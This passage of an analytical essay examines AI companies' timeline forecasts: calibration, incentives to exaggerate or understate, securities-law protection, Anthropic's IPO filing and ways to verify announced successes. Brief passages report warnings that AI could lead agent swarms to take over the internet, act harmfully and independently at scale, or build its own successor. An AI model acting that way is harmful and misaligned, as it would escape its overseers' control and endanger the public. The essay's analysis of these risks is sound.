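| Small discoveries in 2026 | Yes | Yes | 50% to 90% |
| "Powerful AI" by early 2027 | Open | Open | 55% to 95% |
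| AGI by 2030 | Open | Open | 50%, as stated |
| AI researcher by March 2028 | Open | Open | 20% to 70% |

### Why these claims can't show calibration

Six of these seven claims have no stated probability, so the ranges in the table are guesses about what the words meant. Whether the speakers look calibrated depends on those guesses. If three out of five claims came true, speakers who meant 60% would look perfectly calibrated, but speakers who meant 95% would do that badly by chance only about 2% of the time.

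The list isn't a fair sample either. People remember bold claims and spectacular failures but forget correct, dull predictions about next year's product. A fair test would need every dated claim that a company made in some period, collected before anyone knew the outcomes. Even that test couldn't show whether a speaker believed the date, since companies have other reasons to announce one.

The list also can't be used to rank the companies. Anthropic predicted the share of code that AI would write, while OpenAI set a goal for its own research, and nobody knows which was harder to get right in 2025. The claims aren't independent either, because one fast or slow year of AI progress would affect most of them.

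Even if companies stated probabilities, they would make too few claims to test their calibration. If a company gave 70% to every claim and only half came true, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would need about 45 independent claims to have an 80% chance of detecting the overconfidence. At two major claims a year, that would take more than 20 years.

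## Why a stated date can differ from what the forecaster believes

A proper scoring rule removes any reason to misreport a belief only if the forecaster cares only about the score. Company leaders also care about investors, recruits and regulators, and independent forecasters care about prizes and reputations. These other incentives can make an exaggerated forecast the best choice.

### How an outside reward shifts the forecast

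Suppose a forecaster believes that an AI system will reach some milestone with probability q, and publicly states the probability p. The forecaster pays a penalty of λ(outcome − p)², which is the Brier score multiplied by a constant, λ, that sets how much errors cost. The forecaster also gains b × p from sounding confident, perhaps because clients pay more for bold predictions. The expected payoff is

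bp − λ[(p − q)² + q(1 − q)].

Raising p is worthwhile until the extra reward, b, equals the extra expected penalty, 2λ(p − q). The best forecast to state is therefore

p = q + b/(2λ),

or the nearest limit if this falls below 0 or above 1.

For example, suppose an analyst has to publish a forecast, loses $1,000 times the squared error, and earns consulting fees of $400 times the stated probability. The fees raise the best probability to state by 400/2,000, or 20 percentage points, so an analyst who believes 30% expects to lose least by stating 50%. Stating 30% has an expected penalty of $210 and earns $120, for an expected net loss of $90. Stating 50% has an expected penalty of $250 but earns $200, for an expected net loss of $50.

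| λ | Shift | Stated probability for a belief of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 2 points | 32% |
| $1,000 | 20 points | 50% |
| $400 | 50 points | 80% |
| $100 | 200 points | 100% |

A reader who knew b and λ could recover the analyst's belief by subtracting the shift, unless the forecast had reached a limit such as 100%. At a λ of $400, every analyst whose belief is 50% or more will state 100%, so a reader can't tell which of those beliefs an analyst holds.

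The same reasoning applies to dates. If the penalty is λ times the squared error in years, and the forecaster gains b for each year earlier the stated date is, the best date to state is b/(2λ) years before the average date the forecaster expects. If the forecaster gains the same amount from a later date, the best date to state is that many years after the average.

Nobody routinely scores companies on their timelines, so for them λ is close to zero, and even a small reward for confidence would push the stated probability to 100%. In practice, audiences stop believing a company that sounds too certain, so the reward doesn't keep growing with p. This limits exaggeration, but the limit depends on what the audience finds credible rather than on the company's own beliefs.

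### Prizes and reputations

Forecasting contests can reward exaggeration even when the organisers use a proper score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski et al., 2021) points out that most real-world forecasting takes place in competitions that give prizes only to the highest-ranked people. The tournament that produced the first superforecasters, for example, rewarded them with the title and paid travel to a conference. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) showed that people who care about their rank typically do best by stating more extreme probabilities than they believe. Researchers have also observed this in real contests.

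A prize for the best score can give contestants a reason to exaggerate. Suppose 100 contestants all believe that an event has a 30% chance, and the prize depends on that one question. If they all say 30% and the organisers draw lots, each has a 1% chance of winning. Someone who says 29% instead has a 70% chance, because they win outright if the event doesn't happen. The others can reason the same way and go lower, while a few may say 60% in the hope of being the only winner if the event happens. Exaggerating helps less when the prize depends on many questions, because a contestant is unlikely to be lucky on all of them. Organisers can also remove the incentive by drawing lots for the prize and making each person's chance of winning increase linearly with their proper score.

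Competing for reputation or a prize can push forecasts towards the consensus or away from it. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, compared two mathematical models. In the first, forecasters want to seem well informed. Good information usually points near the truth, and the truth is most likely to be near the consensus, so an unusual forecast suggests poor information. Forecasters therefore shade their forecasts towards the consensus if readers take them at face value, but give vaguer forecasts if readers expect this shading. In the second model, forecasters compete for a single prize and exaggerate their differences from the consensus, because they would share the prize with fewer rivals if they were right.

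Suppose the consensus date for some AI milestone is 2034, and a researcher expects 2031 after weighing both the consensus and her own evidence. She might say 2032 to protect her reputation, or 2030 to win a contest.

Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, looked for effects of publicity-seeking in twenty years of forecasts of US economic growth. In their model, employers pay forecasters for accuracy and for the publicity they bring when they are right. Forecasters with identical information then make different predictions, because a correct forecast attracts little attention if everyone else made it too. In the data, independent forecasting firms, which had the most to gain from publicity, differed most from the consensus. This fits the model, though these firms may also have used different methods and sincerely disagreed.

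An AI commentator with a newsletter to sell is in a similar position to those independent firms. An academic who fears looking foolish has more reason to stay near the consensus. A reader therefore can't tell whether forecasters' dates are too early or too late just from knowing that the forecasters care about their reputations.

### What AI companies gain from an early date

AI developers need investors to pay for results that may be years away. In its filing for an initial public offering, Anthropic disclosed commitments to buy computing power that *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi) puts at roughly $800 billion. Its 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026). Investors who thought highly capable AI was 25 years away would have little reason to pay for that much computing now. On 18 November 2026,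 Anthropic priced its shares at $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (SmartAsset, *Anthropic IPO*). OpenAI has put off a public listing until at least 2027, but it raised about $11 billion privately in early November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (SmartAsset, *OpenAI Stock IPO*).

Recruitment creates a similar incentive. Christopher reports in *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* that the companies compete for leading researchers who demand multimillion-dollar offers. A researcher who expects a breakthrough at one company in two years has a reason to join now, especially if part of the pay is in shares.

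An early date can also support almost any position on regulation. It makes new safety rules look urgent, but it also makes slowing down look risky, because a rival country could get ahead. In September 2026 OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called for voluntary slowdowns and mandatory safety rules. Kahn reports that he also wrote that the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly was the need to build defensive systems. Both arguments are more persuasive if dangerous AI is close.

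Some people in Silicon Valley accuse Dario Amodei of exaggerating the risks of AI to help Anthropic's reputation and business. He replied in a November 2025 interview (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*) that people can already verify some of his claims and that others depend on the future. "We're not always gonna be right, but we're calling it as best we can," he said. The motive his critics identify doesn't show that he disbelieves his forecasts. People who expect powerful AI soon are also more likely to found companies to build it, so founders with a commercial interest in AI would tend to give early dates even if they were all sincere.

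### Control over the outcome and the evidence

Unlike a weather forecaster, a company can influence the outcome it forecasts. It can assign more staff and chips to a goal after announcing it, and the announcement itself may make success more likely. If a company has a 40% chance of reaching a goal without announcing it, but the announcement attracts enough money to raise that chance to 50%, then 50% is an accurate forecast once the goal is announced.

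Companies also define many of the events they predict. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety rules, includes a threshold for dramatically faster progress caused by AI. Anthropic wrote the threshold and measures its own progress towards it, and in November 2026 it told investors that it was considering changes to the policy. It may have good reasons for revising the rules, but forecasters have to predict the company's decisions as well as its technology, as they do with OpenAI's risk ratings.

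Choosing what to publish can mislead people even if every published number is correct. Suppose a company tracks ten independent internal measures, and each has a 20% chance of looking impressive by luck. The chance that at least one will look impressive is 89%, so if the company publishes only its best result, that result will usually look impressive.

Company staff see unreleased models, early training results and chip delivery dates that outsiders don't, so an exaggerated company forecast can still contain more information than an unbiased forecast from outside. But this advantage is smaller than it seems. Anthropic told investors that it had previously failed to notice a substantial acceleration in its own development while it was happening.

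### Reasons to name a later date or claim less

A company may prefer a late date if an early one would alarm the public, alert rivals or invite regulation. Managers may also set easy targets so that they can beat them. A company whose own policy requires extra safeguards above some level of capability saves money and time if it judges its models to be just below that level. In these cases, b in the formula is negative and the stated probability is too low.

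The sign of b can differ between audiences, and even between claims to the same audience. Anthropic told investors that Claude had "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history", but also that it didn't expect revenue to keep growing at comparable rates, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The first statement helps sell shares, and the second protects the company if investors later complain that it promised too much.

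### The legal protection for forecasts

The US Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a "safe harbour" that protects companies' forward-looking statements, including predictions and management's plans for future products, from lawsuits by private investors. A company can qualify by identifying the statement as forward-looking and adding meaningful warnings about what could make the results different. It is also protected if the investors can't prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading. Several federal appeals courts have held that either is enough, so meaningful warnings can protect even a forecast that the speaker didn't believe.

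The protection has important limits. It doesn't cover:

- statements made in connection with an IPO
- companies that don't yet file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator
- claims about the present or the past, such as "our system already does this"
- enforcement by the SEC itself.

Anthropic's IPO filing therefore fell outside the safe harbour, though its later forecasts can qualify now that it is a listed company. OpenAI can't use the safe harbour until it starts filing regular reports. Private companies still have to obey the general laws against fraud when they sell shares.

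In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue over an opinion in an IPO filing or similar document if the company didn't sincerely hold it, or if omitting facts about its basis made the statement misleading. A company that wrote "we believe we will have an automated researcher by 2028" in such a filing would be at risk if it didn't disclose internal tests that clearly suggested otherwise.

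Legal risk thus depends on what executives believed and disclosed, not on whether their probabilities were calibrated. The law raises λ for a lie but hardly at all for an overconfident forecast. A company that sincerely gives 90% to events that happen half the time can keep doing so indefinitely if it includes the right warnings.

### Anthropic's filing compared with its publicity

In late October 2026, Anthropic released its registration statement, the document US companies file before selling shares to the public, and amended it on 2 November. Readers can compare the filing with what the company and its leaders said elsewhere.

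| Event | Where Anthropic or its leaders described it | Date | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Powerful AI" arrives | Submission to the US government, March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Expected |
| An AI model fully trains its successor | Prediction by co-founder Jack Clark, May 2026 | By the end of 2028 | 60% or more |
| AI becomes able to develop its own successor | Company web page, June 2026 | Sooner than most institutions are prepared for | "Could" |
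| AI becomes capable of leading a swarm of agents that could take over the internet | Warning by Amodei, September 2026 | Within 6 to 12 months | "Could" |
| AI-driven progress crosses the company's own threshold | Amended registration statement, November 2026 | Soon | "May" |

Clark's prediction, reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), is the only one with a numerical probability. If he meant 60%, his Brier score will be 0.16 if the event happens in time and 0.36 if it doesn't. A month later, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* called the same development "not inevitable" and marked it on a timeline as "20XX?".

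Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports Amodei's warning alongside extracts from the filing, in which Anthropic describes AI systems that could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" but gives no date. A lawyer would advise a company to leave dates out of such a document whether or not its leaders believed them, so the omission doesn't show that Amodei disbelieves his own date. Anthropic was even more restrained when it announced that it had submitted a confidential draft, writing only that the share sale would "depend on market conditions and other factors".

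The threshold statement comes from the filing's section on risks, which takes up 93 of its 335 pages. Companies have an incentive to make such sections long, because leaving out a risk can lead to a lawsuit, while including one that never happens has almost no downside. The IPO specialist Jay Ritter notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly list a great many risks before going public. The word "may" in this section is therefore weak evidence that the company thinks something is likely.

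The factual statements around it are better evidence, because Anthropic could face lawsuits if they were false. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), says Anthropic wrote that its expectation was based on internal measurements and future models, and that it had judged that no current model was over the threshold. In the same amendment, the company admitted that it had missed an earlier acceleration. An Israeli report, ynet's *אנת'רופיק מזהירה*, points out that Anthropic didn't specify when this had happened or whether AI was always the cause. The admission is still more credible than a boast, because it makes the company look less in control.

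Readers disagree about whether Anthropic's filing exaggerates or plays down what is coming. IT之家 mentions sceptics who see it as partly an advertisement that helps to sell shares by claiming the company is close to self-improving AI. thezvi thinks Anthropic played down the danger to sound like a normal company. He also notes that the company describes AI-driven AI development as central to its business plan and says it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. These readings can both be true, because a company selling shares benefits from making its technology sound powerful and its dangers sound manageable.

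### How much a company's announcement of success proves

After the deadline, the company often announces the result itself, as OpenAI did with its research intern. The more likely the company would have been to announce success even if it had failed, the less its announcement should change a reader's mind.

Suppose, for illustration, that a company would announce success with probability 0.95 if it had met its target and 0.6 if it hadn't. The second probability can be this high even if nobody lies, because an honest but hopeful employee can conclude that the company has met a vague target. An announcement multiplies the odds that the company succeeded by 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6. Silence multiplies them by 0.05/0.4, or 0.125.

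| Chance of success before any news | After an announcement | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 5% |
| 50% | 61% | 11% |
| 80% | 86% | 33% |

On these numbers, silence after the deadline is much stronger evidence than an announcement. Repeating the announcement in interviews and news reports adds no evidence, because every repetition depends on the same judgement by the company.

Supporting data can make an announcement more convincing, particularly when some figures are unflattering, because a company that wanted only to impress people would have little reason to publish low success rates.

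### Remedies

Fixing the criteria in advance makes it harder to announce success after a failure. For a research assistant, a company could state which tasks count, how often the system must succeed and how much human help it may have. If this reduced the chance of a false announcement from 0.6 to 0.2, an announcement would multiply the odds of real success by 4.75, and a reader who had thought success 50% likely would now think it 83% likely. Fixing the criteria takes little effort, but the chosen test may become outdated before the deadline.

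An outside judge would help more. If a judge would confirm a real success 90% of the time and a false one 10% of the time, a confirmation would multiply the odds of success by nine, raising a 50% probability to 90%. The judge would need access to unreleased systems, which only the company can give. Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and they could serve as judges. Their rulings would deserve less trust if the company could choose its evaluators freely or end their access after an unwelcome result.

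Asking companies for probabilities isn't enough by itself, because a company can exaggerate a number as easily as a sentence. If λ is zero, the formula gives 100% for any positive b. A stated probability becomes useful when someone publishes its score, but a company makes so few major claims that its record would stay short for years. Companies could build a record sooner by adding short-term forecasts, such as their models' benchmark scores in six months.

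Independent forecasters don't share the company's commercial incentives, but they lack inside information. A platform could ask them two questions about the same target: whether the company will announce success by the deadline, and whether an outside panel will agree by then. If forecasters gave 80% to the announcement and 45% to the panel's agreement, their forecasts would imply at least a 35% chance that the company will claim a success the panel doesn't confirm by the deadline. Readers would know before the deadline how much to discount the claim.

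A serious objection to scoring is that companies may respond by saying less. The analyst in the earlier example had to publish a forecast, and even the best one led to an expected loss of $50. If free to stay silent, that analyst would do so. An analyst who put the probability at 90% would still publish, but would say 100% and expect to gain $300. If companies behaved the same way, the public would hear only from the most confident ones and lose the uncertain forecasts that are often more useful for planning. Congress created the safe harbour in 1995 partly out of a similar fear that lawsuits were discouraging companies from publishing forecasts.

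Measuring each forecast against a baseline reduces this problem. Suppose the analyst's penalty were compared with the $250 that someone who always says 50% would pay, and the analyst kept any difference. An honest forecast would then never have an expected loss. The analyst who believes 30% would still say 50% but would no longer prefer silence. For companies, the reward would have to be a better public reputation, so journalists and researchers would need to give credit for an honest 40% forecast of something that didn't happen. They should criticize companies most harshly for changing the criteria after the fact, since that can mislead people without making forecasts more informative.
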